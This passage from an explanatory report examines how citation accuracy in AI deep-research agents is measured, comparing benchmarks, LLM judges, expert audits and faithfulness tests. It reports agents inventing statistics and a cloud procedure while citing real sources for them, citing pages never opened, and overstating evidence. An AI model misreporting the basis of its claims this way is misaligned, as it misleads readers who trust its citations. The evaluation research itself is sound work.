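*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) describes a benchmark that counts partial support in full towards precision but not at all towards recall. It also calculates precision for each claim and then averages the results, so a claim with many citations doesn't outweigh the rest. If uncited sentences are left out of that average, the bus report scores 1 for sentences 1 and 2 and 0 for sentence 4. Its precision is then 67% and its recall is still 25%, although the report and the reading of its sources haven't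 changed.

### Testing citations together or one by one

Liu's cycling sentence is an example of a claim that draws on several sources. Suppose it cites three sources, where A and C both cover cardiovascular health and B covers cholesterol.

| Method | Citations that count | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 3 of 3 | Each supports part of the sentence, and only together do they support all of it |
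| ALCE | 1 of 3 | A and C can each stand in for the other, so both count as irrelevant |
| FACT, if the judge extracts the whole sentence | 0 of 3 | No source supports the whole sentence alone |

FACT would credit all three citations if the judge split the sentence and matched each half with the right sources, so its score here also depends on the extraction step.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that ALCE wrongly penalises citations like A and C. They knew of Liu's rule but couldn't automate it, because no existing model could recognise partial support and ChatGPT did poorly in their tests. According to the survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025), later researchers proposed using language models as judges in place of the inference model. Judges in newer methods such as *DEEPRUBRIC* give three-way verdicts, though this alone doesn't show how often those verdicts are right.

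Tests of real agents show this effect. Shi and colleagues built DualGraph, a research agent that keeps an outline of its report and a separate knowledge graph, a map of the people, things and ideas it has read about and how they relate. The agent looks for gaps in the graph to decide what to search for next. They ran DualGraph on *DeepResearch Bench* with and without the knowledge graph, using GPT-5 as the underlying model. With the graph, the agent's reports had more effective citations (79.7 per task against 66.1) and scored higher for overall quality, but citation accuracy fell from 61.2% to 57.6%. Accuracy fell by a similar amount with GPT-4.1.

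Shi and colleagues suspected that the agent scored lower with the graph because FACT penalised it for combining sources, rather than because the graph had made it more careless. When they had all the citations for each claim assessed together in 20 randomly chosen cases, accuracy was almost the same with the graph (90.5%) as without it (90.4%).

Twenty cases is a small sample, and Shi and colleagues had an interest in showing that their agent hadn't got worse. Part of the rise from about 60% to 90% may also come from the choice of cases, since the lower figures cover the whole benchmark. But both versions' scores rose so much that the change in testing rule probably explains much of the increase. Much the same reports may score 60% for citation accuracy under one rule and 90% under another, so comparing figures from different papers is risky unless the rules match.

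Testing citations together can miss a worthless citation when another one supports the sentence. If the bus report cited both the brochure and the nonexistent Source 3 for battery life, the sentence would pass on the strength of the brochure alone. Liu and colleagues and ALCE therefore test citations together for recall but still check each one for precision. FACT only tests them one by one. Under that test, an agent is safest paraphrasing a single page, but people commission research reports largely to have someone combine several sources.

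## How often current agents' citations fail, and where the errors enter

Onweller and colleagues at the consulting firm PwC tested citations one by one in reports from 14 language models. They ran each model as a research agent with web search and required it to use a set citation format and do a minimum amount of searching. The 130 questions came from *DeepResearch Bench* and from BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online.

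A program split each report into sentences and paired each sentence with the pages it cited. Every pair then went through three checks:

1. Does the link work? The page has to load.
2. Is the page relevant? An LLM judge receives up to 5,000 characters of the page and decides whether it covers the same topic as the sentence.
3. Does the page support the facts? An LLM judge looks in the page for the facts, numbers and dates in the sentence.

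The researchers call the third check "Fact Check", but the judge compares the sentence only with the cited page, so it measures support and not truth. These are the results for eight of the models:

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Facts are supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
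| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

All eleven proprietary models scored above 94% for links and above 80% for relevance, but only 39% to 77% of their citations passed the support check. GPT-5.4's citations nearly always led to a page on the right subject, but by this measure the page contained the cited facts less than half the time. The three open-weight models often failed earlier, producing a report with citations for only 17% to 40% of the questions.

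Each model may have answered as few as 30 questions, rather than 130. The share of questions for which each model produced a cited report is always a multiple of one thirtieth, and several of these shares, such as 83.3% and 96.7%, are impossible with 130 questions.

### What counts as a failure

Some of the 52% of GPT-5.4's citations that failed the support check may have been correct. The judge fails a citation if the page contradicts the sentence, if the facts are absent, or if the answer is uncertain. Facts can be absent because the agent made them up, but also because the download tool missed a table or the page has changed since the agent read it. They might also come after the point where the program cut off the text, but Onweller and colleagues mention the 5,000-character limit only for the relevance check, so it isn't clear whether it affected the support scores.

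The way the program matches citations to sentences can also lower the score. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program applies it to all the uncited sentences before it. Suppose the bus report cited Source 1 at the end of this passage: "Many towns are replacing their diesel buses. Energy costs for electric buses are 40% lower." Source 1 fully supports the second sentence, but the program would also apply it to the first and record a failure there.

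The judge may have been too strict as well. Members of the same team later tested eight LLM judges on a similar task. As Leung, Lumer and colleagues found in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), the judges wrongly rejected between 18% and 47% of the citations that did support their sentences. If a judge rejects 30% of good citations and accepts 5% of bad ones, a measured score of 48% corresponds to a true rate of about 66%:

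(0.48 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.30 − 0.05) ≈ 0.66

This is only an illustration, because the eight judges were tested on a single document full of planted errors and may have different error rates on ordinary reports.

Studies that define failure differently get very different rates. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, examined 761,495 citations in ordinary search answers from ten models and judged that 30.6% misrepresented their source, with rates from 12.3% to 44.9% depending on the model. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, counted a citation as unfaithful only if the page contradicted the answer. In their tests, which included newer models such as GPT-5.6 Luna, between 1.0% and 9.4% of answers had such a citation. Contradiction is therefore probably much rarer than the PwC scores might suggest, although Walters and colleagues used short factual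 questions, which give a model fewer chances to go wrong than a long report does.

Newer research agents still differ widely in how well they handle evidence. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) graded the evidence in reports on a 100-point scale. ChatGPT's agent with GPT-6 scored 86, Claude's with Opus 5 scored 70, and Google's with Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 46. These grades also cover source quality and aren't support rates.

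### Does more searching make citations worse?

Onweller and colleagues also ran two of their models with seven different limits on the number of tool calls, such as searches. The share of citations that passed the support check fell as the limit rose:

| Tool calls allowed | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
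| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The average fall was 42 percentage points, while the scores for links and relevance stayed above 92%. The researchers call this strong evidence of "information overload". They suggest that a model combining more passages is more likely to mix up which fact came from which source. They see a similar pattern across the 14 models. GPT-5 Mini produced the most cited statements, 1,272, and had the lowest support score of any proprietary model.

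In the experiment, support fell as the limit on tool calls rose, for two models and one scoring method. This doesn't show that overload was the cause, because other things change when an agent searches more. An agent with two tool calls can't read much, so its report probably stays close to one or two source pages. With a hundred calls, the report is likely to be longer and make more detailed claims, some based on snippets from pages the agent never opened. If its paragraphs also have more sentences per citation, the matching rule will produce more failures. Any of these changes could lower the score even if the model kept perfect track of its sources.

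The decline also has an odd shape if overload caused it. More than half of GPT-5.4's fall came between 2 and 10 calls, and 10 calls don't return much material for a model of this kind. It lost only another 9 points between 10 and 100. Some of the decline may be chance. The researchers don't give the number of citations behind each percentage, and some percentages could come from very few, since 78.6% is 11 out of 14 and 80.0% is 4 out of 5. A strict judge is a less likely explanation because it would lower the scores at every call limit, unless it had more trouble with the pages that agents cited after longer searches.

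Other experiments give mixed support to the idea that citations fail because models read too much text. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) tested a small model that runs on a laptop. When the model saw 1,500 characters of each retrieved source instead of 400, the share of cited claims with support rose from 45% to 58%. This suggests that seeing too little of a source also causes errors. But 1,500 characters is only a long paragraph, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a model reads a hundred full pages.

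Citing more sources doesn't always go with worse citations. In the search answers that Seo and colleagues studied, the failure rate fell from 35% to 28% as the number of citations per answer rose. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) found that at least 22% of the conclusions in each system's reports were materially stronger than the evidence cited, on every set of questions. Systems that cited more documents overstated more (a correlation of 0.37), but among reports from the same system the correlation was close to zero (0.03). Differences between models, rather than the number of citations, may likewise explain the pattern that the PwC team saw across 14 models.

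Agents may also make mistakes because they don't open the pages they cite. When GPT-5.6 Luna used its own search tool, it relied on snippets alone in 54% of the cases that Walters and colleagues examined. In one case, they asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. The model ran one search, opened none of the 18 results and answered yes, citing an old article on PayPal's website. Chriss's successor had taken over five months earlier. In the researchers' controlled tests, 6.4% of answers written from snippets had a citation that contradicted them, compared with 2.3% of answers that cited a page the model had opened.

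But opening more pages may not be enough. In the tests by Singha Roy and colleagues, Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited, yet Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol overstated their evidence less than the other five systems.

Some of the best support for overload comes from Zhan and colleagues, who followed the individual steps of several agents' research. The agents used much less of what they found in later rounds, even when that material was more relevant. An agent that has stopped taking in new material might well cite the wrong pages for its later claims, but the researchers didn't test this. Overload is a reasonable hypothesis that still needs a direct test, such as giving a model the same question and useful sources each time and varying only the number of irrelevant pages.

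### Tracing errors to a sub-agent

A score for the finished report can't show where an error entered. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) therefore tested each sub-agent against its own inputs. They studied the three open-source systems that led the *DeepResearch Bench* leaderboard in May 2026: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. All three divide the work similarly. A searcher finds pages and reduces them to extracts or summaries, a researcher turns these into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. MS-Agent also has a reporter, which drafts the chapters. Facts and citations can change whenever one agent passes its work to another.

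The test assumes that everything a sub-agent received was correct and asks only what the sub-agent did with it. For each sentence, an LLM judge works through four steps:

1. It looks for passages in the sub-agent's inputs that support the sentence. If the passages together don't fully support it, the error is a **hallucination**.
2. It sets aside any passages that came without citations. If the others can't support the sentence, the error is **uncited input reliance**.
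3. It looks for citations on the sentence itself. If there are none, the error is **uncited output**.
4. It keeps only the passages whose citations the sentence repeats. If these don't support the sentence, the error is **insufficient citations**.

AI-Q made all four errors:

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | The orchestrator described a Japanese study of what shoppers would pay for food safety, and added points that weren't in any of its inputs. |
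| Uncited input reliance | The orchestrator repeated a point about how some financial models show which data they use, which a researcher had written without a citation. |
| Uncited output | A researcher cited Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 letter to shareholders, and the orchestrator repeated the point without the citation. |
| Insufficient citations | A researcher cited a PwC press release for a $1 billion investment, but took the claim that this was 0.5% of annual fee income from documents it didn't cite. |

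To check the method, pairs of people labelled 50 sentences, and a third person settled any disagreements. The judge matched their labels 76% of the time (Cohen's kappa 0.62). Agreement between the people was only a little higher (kappa 0.71).

Hirsch and colleagues then ran the three systems on 20 questions and sampled up to ten sentences per question from each type of sub-agent. These are the shares with an error:

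| Sub-agent | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher: extracts from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | Not tested |
| Searcher: summary of one page | None | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Searcher: summary of several pages | 62.0% | None | None |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter | None | 61.6% | None |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Sub-agents that handled one page at a time made the fewest errors, and most of those that combined several sources made many more. The underlying model also matters. MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit both summarise single pages, but MS-Agent, using GPT-5 nano, had an error rate of 0.9%, while TrajectoryKit, using the small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, had a rate of 14.9%. TrajectoryKit uses gpt-oss-20b for every role, whereas the other two systems give the orchestrator a much stronger model than the researcher. This may explain why their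 orchestrators did better, but nobody has yet run the same system with the models swapped.

Many of a sub-agent's errors never reach the reader, because the orchestrator doesn't use everything it receives. Hirsch and colleagues therefore also traced each unsupported sentence in the final reports back to its origin. In AI-Q, 84.7% of these errors arose in the orchestrator and 14.8% in the researcher, even though the researcher made errors more than twice as often. Hallucinations made up about 31% of the errors in the final reports and about the same share of the orchestrator's own errors. The rest were citation errors.

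The 84.7% figure probably overstates the orchestrator's role, because the tracing begins with the orchestrator and stops at the first error. If a researcher invents a fact and the orchestrator repeats it without a citation, the method records only the orchestrator's missing citation, not the researcher's invention.

When the orchestrator makes no error of its own, the tracing can uncover invented claims that a reader would struggle to notice. One of AI-Q's researchers made up a procedure, including commands, for scheduling computing capacity on Google's cloud service, and cited a real page of Google's documentation. The orchestrator kept the citation but turned the procedure into a vaguer recommendation, which looks more cautious but is still based on the invented procedure.

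### Two repairs

These results suggested two changes to AI-Q. The first replaced the researchers' notes with the original extracts from the pages they cited, since the extracts had far fewer errors. The second added one sentence to the orchestrator's instructions, telling it not to use information without citations behind it. Hirsch and colleagues tested each change separately on 50 questions:

| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Overall quality |
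|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5 ± 3.9 | 87.6 ± 3.0 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Extracts instead of notes | 69.7 ± 4.1 | 94.1 ± 2.0 | 52.4 ± 0.7 |
| Added instruction | 69.6 ± 3.2 | 91.0 ± 2.3 | 52.6 ± 0.6 |

The numbers after ± are standard errors, which measure how much a score might vary by chance. Each change raised recall by about 5 points, but the scores have standard errors of 3 to 4 points, so the true gains could be much smaller. The evidence that using extracts raised precision, by 6.5 points, is somewhat stronger. Neither change made a clear difference to overall quality.

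The added instruction mostly stopped the orchestrator from leaving out citations, with uncited output falling from 48% to 13% of its errors. Citation errors of all kinds fell only from 70% to 60%, so the other two kinds, sentences that relied on uncited notes and sentences that lacked some of the citations they needed, must have grown from 22% to 47% of its errors.

### A missing citation and an invented claim

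Citation recall gives a sentence no credit whether the agent left out a good citation or invented the claim. If the orchestrator drops the citation to the Berkshire letter, the evidence is still in the researcher's notes, so someone could put the citation back. If it invents a statistic, there is no citation to restore, and a reader may act on the invented number. A developer can fix dropped citations by improving how citations pass between sub-agents. Fixing invented claims may require a better model or a check on each claim before the report goes out.

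Low recall can have different causes. Among the three systems, recall was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. MS-Agent lost some of its recall because its reports sometimes cited the ID of an internal note, which means nothing to a reader, instead of the original document. Hallucinations made up only about 11% of MS-Agent's errors, but 95% of TrajectoryKit's. TrajectoryKit's orchestrator repeatedly cited real sources for precise statistics it had made up.

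Multiplying the share of sentences that failed by the share of errors that were hallucinations gives a rough estimate of how many sentences each system invented, at least in part:

| System | Sentences without full support | Errors that were hallucinations | Estimated share invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 41.3% | 31% | 13% |
| MS-Agent | 71.5% | 11% | 8% |
| TrajectoryKit | 92.9% | 95% | 88% |

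AI-Q has twice the recall of MS-Agent, but MS-Agent may invent no more than AI-Q. It is uncertain which invents more, because the tracing can miss an invention by MS-Agent's reporter if the orchestrator then makes a citation error. TrajectoryKit clearly differs from both.

A hallucination in this sense can still be true. Some of the points AI-Q added about the Japanese study appeared on the page it cited, but not in the material the orchestrator received. The model may have learned them in training.

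In other cases the model has read the evidence but fails to cite it. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) describes a test that required models to back up clinical claims with exact quotations. Claude Opus 5 fully supported only 37.1% of its claims with the quotations it gave. When an LLM judge searched the rest of what the model had read for supporting evidence, the figure rose to 85.1%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, still did poorly after the same search, so missing quotations explain less of its low score.

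Zhan and colleagues tested six research agents on 100 questions chosen to provoke hallucinations. They counted claims that nothing the agent had retrieved supported separately from claims for which the agent had found evidence but cited the wrong page. Together, these errors affected 22% of claims for each of the agents from Google, OpenAI and Perplexity. The share of claims with no retrieved support was 14.6% for OpenAI's agent, 11.0% for Google's and 9.8% for Perplexity's. A score that counted both errors alike would rate the three agents equally, although OpenAI's fabricated claims at about 1.5 times the rate of Perplexity's.

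## How far the checkers can be trusted

Every support score depends on a person or a language model deciding whether a source backs a claim, and both make mistakes. Researchers usually test the model by having people label some of the same citations and counting how often their labels match the model's.

### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Agreement is the share of items that two raters label the same way. It can look high simply because one label is common. If two raters each accept 90% of an agent's citations at random, they will still agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

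κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement that chance would produce, given how often each rater uses each label.

In *Verifiable by Construction*, a person and an LLM judge labelled 70 pairs of clinical claims and quotations as fully supported, partially supported or neither. They agreed on 64 pairs, or 91.4%. The person labelled 34 pairs fully supported, 28 partially supported and 8 neither, while the judge's counts were 30, 30 and 10. Chance agreement is therefore (34×30 + 28×30 + 8×10) / 70², or 39.6%, and kappa is (0.914 − 0.396) / (1 − 0.396), or 0.86. Two people labelling the same pairs had a kappa of 0.85. Seo and colleagues report similarly high values for their judge, between 0.79 and 0.88 against the majority vote of three people.

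A much larger comparison, *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, had a worse result. Human assessors and GPT-4o labelled 6,742 pairs of sentences and cited passages as full, partial or no support, and agreed on 56% of them. Their label counts imply that they would agree on about 34% by chance, so kappa is only about 0.33. GPT-4o was more lenient, finding no support in 18% of all pairs, compared with 35% for the assessors.

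The assessors made mistakes too, so the 56% isn't GPT-4o's accuracy. Another person judged 537 of the disputed pairs afresh. On pairs the assessors had judged without help, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original assessor 31% of the time. Some assessors had missed a statement in the middle of a passage, or seemed to rely on what they already knew about the topic. GPT-4o sometimes ignored the end of a sentence, and it confused police with security specialists. One more opinion doesn't settle who was right, but it shows that human labels are an unreliable standard.

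Adding more LLM judges doesn't solve this. A second model, Llama 3.1, mostly agreed with GPT-4o on the disputed pairs, but the two may share the same habits. Jeong's two judges likewise agreed with each other more than with a human reader. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) argues that a jury of models still has no link to the correct answer. The same problem affects the error rates Leung and colleagues found for eight citation judges, because the labels they used as the standard came from a council of six LLM judges.

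### Experts and claims with known answers

To measure accuracy rather than agreement, researchers need claims whose answers they already know. *DeepFact*, a paper from Duke University, Amazon and Boston University, hid such claims among ordinary ones from research agents' reports. The checkers were PhD students in fields such as control theory and public health. Each had published as first author in the area and chose the three reports they felt most confident about.

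The students' task was harder than checking a citation because they had to decide whether the wider literature supported a claim, with no equally credible source contradicting it. Of the 143 hidden test claims, 120 contained an error that the researchers had planted. For example, the researchers changed one report's estimate of about one antibiotic resistance gene per 1,000 soil bacteria to one per 300. The students knew that there were hidden tests and that they would get full pay only if they passed.

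Working unaided, the students judged 87 of the 143 claims correctly (60.8%). Only 23 of the claims were sound, so at least 33 of the students' 56 mistakes came from accepting a planted error. Someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. The students might have done better on an ordinary mix of claims, but the result is still troubling, because spotting errors is the main reason to hire an expert checker.

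The researchers concluded that a benchmark shouldn't treat experts' first labels as final. Their alternative, "audit-then-score", has four steps:

1. An automated checker gives a verdict on every claim, with its reasons.
2. Where its verdict differs from the current label, it submits its evidence as a challenge.
3. An auditor compares the evidence with the reasons for the current label, and changes the label if the challenge is stronger.
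4. The researchers score the checker against the revised labels.

The students acted as auditors for three rounds, with a stronger checker each time:

| Round | Checker | Experts' accuracy on known-answer claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 60.8% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% |

When the experts and the checker disagreed in the first audit, the experts usually ended up with the right answer. They changed their minds on 32 of the 40 claims where the checker was right, and kept their answer on 19 of the 23 where it was wrong. After the audit they were more accurate than the checker on its own, which scored 73%. But they corrected none of the 16 claims that both had got wrong. No comparison group rechecked the claims without a checker's help, so part of the improvement may come from taking a second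 look.

The researchers then fixed the labels and tested several checkers on 621 claims, including the hidden ones:

| Checker | Accuracy | Supported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 58.3% |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 98.9% |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 88.2% |

All four checkers used GPT-4.1. SAFE compares claims with short search extracts, and it rejected most of the supported claims, whose evidence was often spread through a whole document. GPT-Researcher accepted nearly all the supported claims, but it also accepted many unsupported ones because it had found something on the same topic. DeepFact-Eval, the team's own checker, searches for documents and then uses detailed follow-up questions to examine each one. Its accuracy rose to 87.2% with GPT-5.

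The comparison favours DeepFact-Eval, because its challenges helped to set the labels in rounds 2 and 3, while SAFE, FIRE and GPT-Researcher were not used to challenge them. It isn't clear how much this matters, but DeepFact-Eval also scored 84.6% and 82.0% on two older sets of claims whose labels it had not influenced, so the advantage probably doesn't explain most of its performance. On a third set, ExpertQA, it matched only 55% of the labels. When experts reviewed 30 of the claims where it disagreed with the labels, without seeing either verdict, they agreed with DeepFact-Eval on 28.

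### Do the labels drift towards the model?

If experts revise their labels after reading a model's arguments, the labels may come to reflect the model's opinions, which would raise its score without any improvement in its work. There is good evidence that people can be influenced this way. In the TREC comparison, assessors' agreement with GPT-4o rose from 56% to 72% when they could see its label first, although the two sets of judgments covered different topics. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment in which 410 people labelled the themes in community conversations. Those who saw a model's suggestions often adopted them and felt more confident, though they worked no faster. Grading the model against the resulting labels significantly raised its measured performance.

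The *DeepFact* team acknowledges that repeated revisions could tune a benchmark to the reasoning style or search habits of the models involved. Their main safeguard is to keep testing the labels on the hidden claims, whose answers don't depend on any debate. They also plan to have experts re-audit the benchmark whenever revisions have changed more than about 5% of its verdicts. Each version includes its reasons and a record of changes so that outsiders can dispute them. During the study, the experts didn't know how good each checker was, and the researchers warned them that both the checker and their own earlier answers could be wrong.

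For clear-cut errors, the hidden claims are convincing evidence against drift towards a model's opinions, because drift can't explain why the experts got 43 more of them right. But planted errors have definite answers, so the hidden claims can't detect drift where the evidence is mixed and people are more likely to defer to a model. Another expert audit might also miss it if the experts can see the model's arguments, as they could when the team rechecked its ordinary labels a month later. A better test would have new experts judge the disputed claims without seeing any model's verdict, although *DeepFact* shows that unaided experts can be unreliable.

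### What human preferences can validate

Many benchmarks test their scores against people's preferences instead of checking claim by claim. People read two or more reports on the same question and choose the one they prefer, and researchers check whether the benchmark's scores favour the same reports. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* examines this method using ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark from the Allen Institute for AI, whose researchers also ran the study. In ScholarQA-CS2, an LLM judge scores each report on citation precision, citation recall, coverage of the expected points and relevance, and the benchmark averages the four scores.

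Five experts ranked reports from six systems, giving 600 pairs of reports, each judged by two people. The results depend on the level at which one compares them:

| Level | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| System | The order of the six systems | Kendall's tau 0.40 |
| Report | Which report in a pair was better | Kendall's tau 0.25, agreement 51.6% |
| Metric | Preferred report and citation precision | Agreement 42.3% |
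| Metric | Preferred report and citation recall | Agreement 41.9% |

The experts agreed with each other on only 55.0% of pairs, counting it as disagreement when one called a tie and another had a preference, so the 51.6% is less bad than it looks. Agreement on the system ranking rose to 0.70 when Elicit was excluded. The experts ranked Elicit fifth, while the benchmark ranked it second. The researchers suspect that converting Elicit's reports to a common format made them less appealing to readers.

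Preferences can therefore give some support to a benchmark's ranking of systems, but they say little about whether its citation scores are right. A reader may prefer a report for its coverage or its style even if the other one has better citations. To test a citation score, people have to judge the citations themselves. When experts did so for questions near their own field, their agreement with the judge on citation recall was 63.3%, compared with 43.3% when the researchers used their overall preferences. Agreement on citation precision didn't improve, possibly because the experts and the judge had picked different claims to check. (Agreement on evidence was also low in *CompareDR*.)

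In a follow-up, 15 researchers checked 80 claims that the LLM judge had also checked. They agreed with it on 69% of decisions about whether a claim was fully supported and 75% of decisions about individual citations. In 85% of the disagreements, the judge was more lenient. The judges that Leung and colleagues tested rejected many good citations, so LLM judges may not all err in the same direction.

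Agreement with the experts also depends on which systems are compared. When the researchers compared only a strong and a weak system, the benchmark agreed with the experts on 83.7% of pairs. With the two best systems, which were close in quality, agreement fell to 43.4%. A developer can therefore get high agreement by including a few poor agents, and this may be little evidence that the benchmark can separate the good ones. Switching to other LLM judges left these weaknesses largely unchanged.

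### How a judge's errors change a comparison

Agreement figures don't show whether a judge makes the same errors with every agent, which matters for rankings. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, set out the arithmetic. Let t be the true share of an agent's claims that have support, a the share of supported claims that the judge accepts, and b the share of unsupported claims that it accepts. Then

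measured score = a × t + b × (1 − t)

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of supported claims and 15% of unsupported ones. One agent has a true support rate of 80% and another 70%:

- First agent: 0.90 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 75%
- Second agent: 0.90 × 0.70 + 0.15 × 0.30 = 67.5%

The order is right, but the gap shrinks from 10 points to 7.5. The measured gap is always the true gap multiplied by a − b, here 0.75. For DeepFact-Eval the factor would be roughly two thirds, since it accepted 88% of supported claims and, judging from its other scores, somewhat over a fifth of unsupported ones. A smaller gap is harder to distinguish from chance, but a developer can compensate by checking more citations.

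Now suppose that the first agent paraphrases its sources and the second copies them. The judge recognises only 80% of the first agent's supported claims, but 95% of the second's. It still accepts 15% of unsupported claims from both:

- First agent: 0.80 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 67%
- Second agent: 0.95 × 0.70 + 0.15 × 0.30 = 71%

The worse agent now leads by 4 points, and checking more citations wouldn't help. These acceptance rates are invented, but a real judge's accuracy can also vary with the material. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6's agreement with people had a kappa of 0.78 when it checked medical concepts, but only 0.24 after researchers altered the concepts.

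A developer who knows a and b can run the formula backwards, as in the earlier estimate for GPT-5.4 and as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends:

t = (measured score − b) / (a − b)

The formula works only with the right error rates for each agent. If the developer uses the average judge's rates of 90% and 15% for both agents in the second example, the estimates are 69% and 75%, and the worse agent's apparent lead grows from 4 points to more than 5. With each agent's own rates, the formula gives the true 80% and 70%.

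The same thing has happened with real models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models' answers to biology exam questions with known correct answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers, and its raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates put Gemma 33 points behind. A method that used separate hand-labelled answers for each model got the order right but estimated Gemma's lead at about 15 points, three times its true size. A developer comparing two research agents would likewise need to label a sample of citations from each, and do so more reliably than the unaided experts in *DeepFact* could.

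## Whether the agent used its sources and did the work it describes

Even a perfect judge of support can't determine how the agent arrived at a sentence, because it compares only the sentence and the page it cites. The bus report gives a battery life of 12 years and cites a manufacturer's brochure. The agent may have read the figure there, or the model may have picked it up in training, written it down and then looked for a page that agreed. The sentence, citation and support score are the same in both cases, but the agent relied on the brochure only in the first.

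*Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) uses "citation faithfulness" to mean that a model relied on the document it cites. The model must have retrieved the document, and the document must support the claim and have had a causal effect on it. The paper calls it "post-rationalization" when a model answers from memory and then finds a document to fit.

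Because reliance is causal, researchers can test it by changing the documents and rerunning the model. Wallat and colleagues propose two such tests. If someone alters the relevant fact in a cited document, the model should change its claim or base it on something else. If someone adds an irrelevant document, the citations should stay the same. They ran only the second test, because they thought the first would require a better understanding of what happens inside the model.

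### An experiment with doctored passages

The model was Command-R+, which the company Cohere had trained to write answers with citations. The experiment had four steps:

1. The model answered 1,444 real users' questions, using five short Wikipedia passages for each.
2. The researchers took a phrase that the model had given a citation, usually about four tokens long, and pasted it onto the end of a different passage.
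3. The model answered the question again with the doctored passage among its sources.
4. If the same phrase appeared in the new answer, the researchers checked whether the model now cited the doctored passage for it. They discarded the 30% to 37% of cases where the phrase had gone.

One question was who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. The model answered "Carl Weathers" and cited two passages. The researchers then added a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address that ended with the stray words "Carl Weathers", and the model cited all three.

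| Passage that received the phrase | Cases | Doctored passage cited |
|---|---|---|
| Random passage | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Passage the model had judged relevant but not cited | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| Passage the model had cited for something else | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The 57% in the paper's abstract is the share of one kind of doctored passage that the model cited. The abstract says "up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness", but the experiment didn't measure how many citations in ordinary answers point to sources the model didn't rely on.

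The result for random passages is the easiest to interpret because Nixon's speech clearly doesn't support the claim. A relevant passage with the answer added at the end is easier to mistake for a real source. To check whether the doctored passages lacked the claim, the researchers gave the model only those passages. It reproduced the phrase in 14% to 21% of cases, compared with at least 30% when given passages it had originally cited. Most of the doctored passages therefore probably didn't contain the claim, though some may have suggested it.

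The experiment also shows less about memory than the term "post-rationalization" suggests. In the *Rocky* example, the model still cited the two original passages. It may have read the answer there and then added a third passage because the words matched. The bad citation to Nixon's speech isn't evidence that the answer came from memory. Cohere's procedure may also have encouraged word matching, because it has the model write an answer without citations before writing one with them. Command-R+ is an old model, and the questions were much simpler than a research task. Wallat and colleagues call for larger studies with more models.

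*FACTUM* (2026) looks inside the model instead. It measures the contributions of two parts of a language model: attention, which draws on the text the model is given, and the feed-forward network, which draws on what the model learned in training. Correct citations consistently had higher "parametric force", one of the paper's scores for what the model contributes from its own parameters, so signs of recall don't show that a citation is bad. The signs of a correct citation also changed with the size of the model. Computing these scores requires access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial research agents don't usually have.

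### Does it matter where a claim came from?

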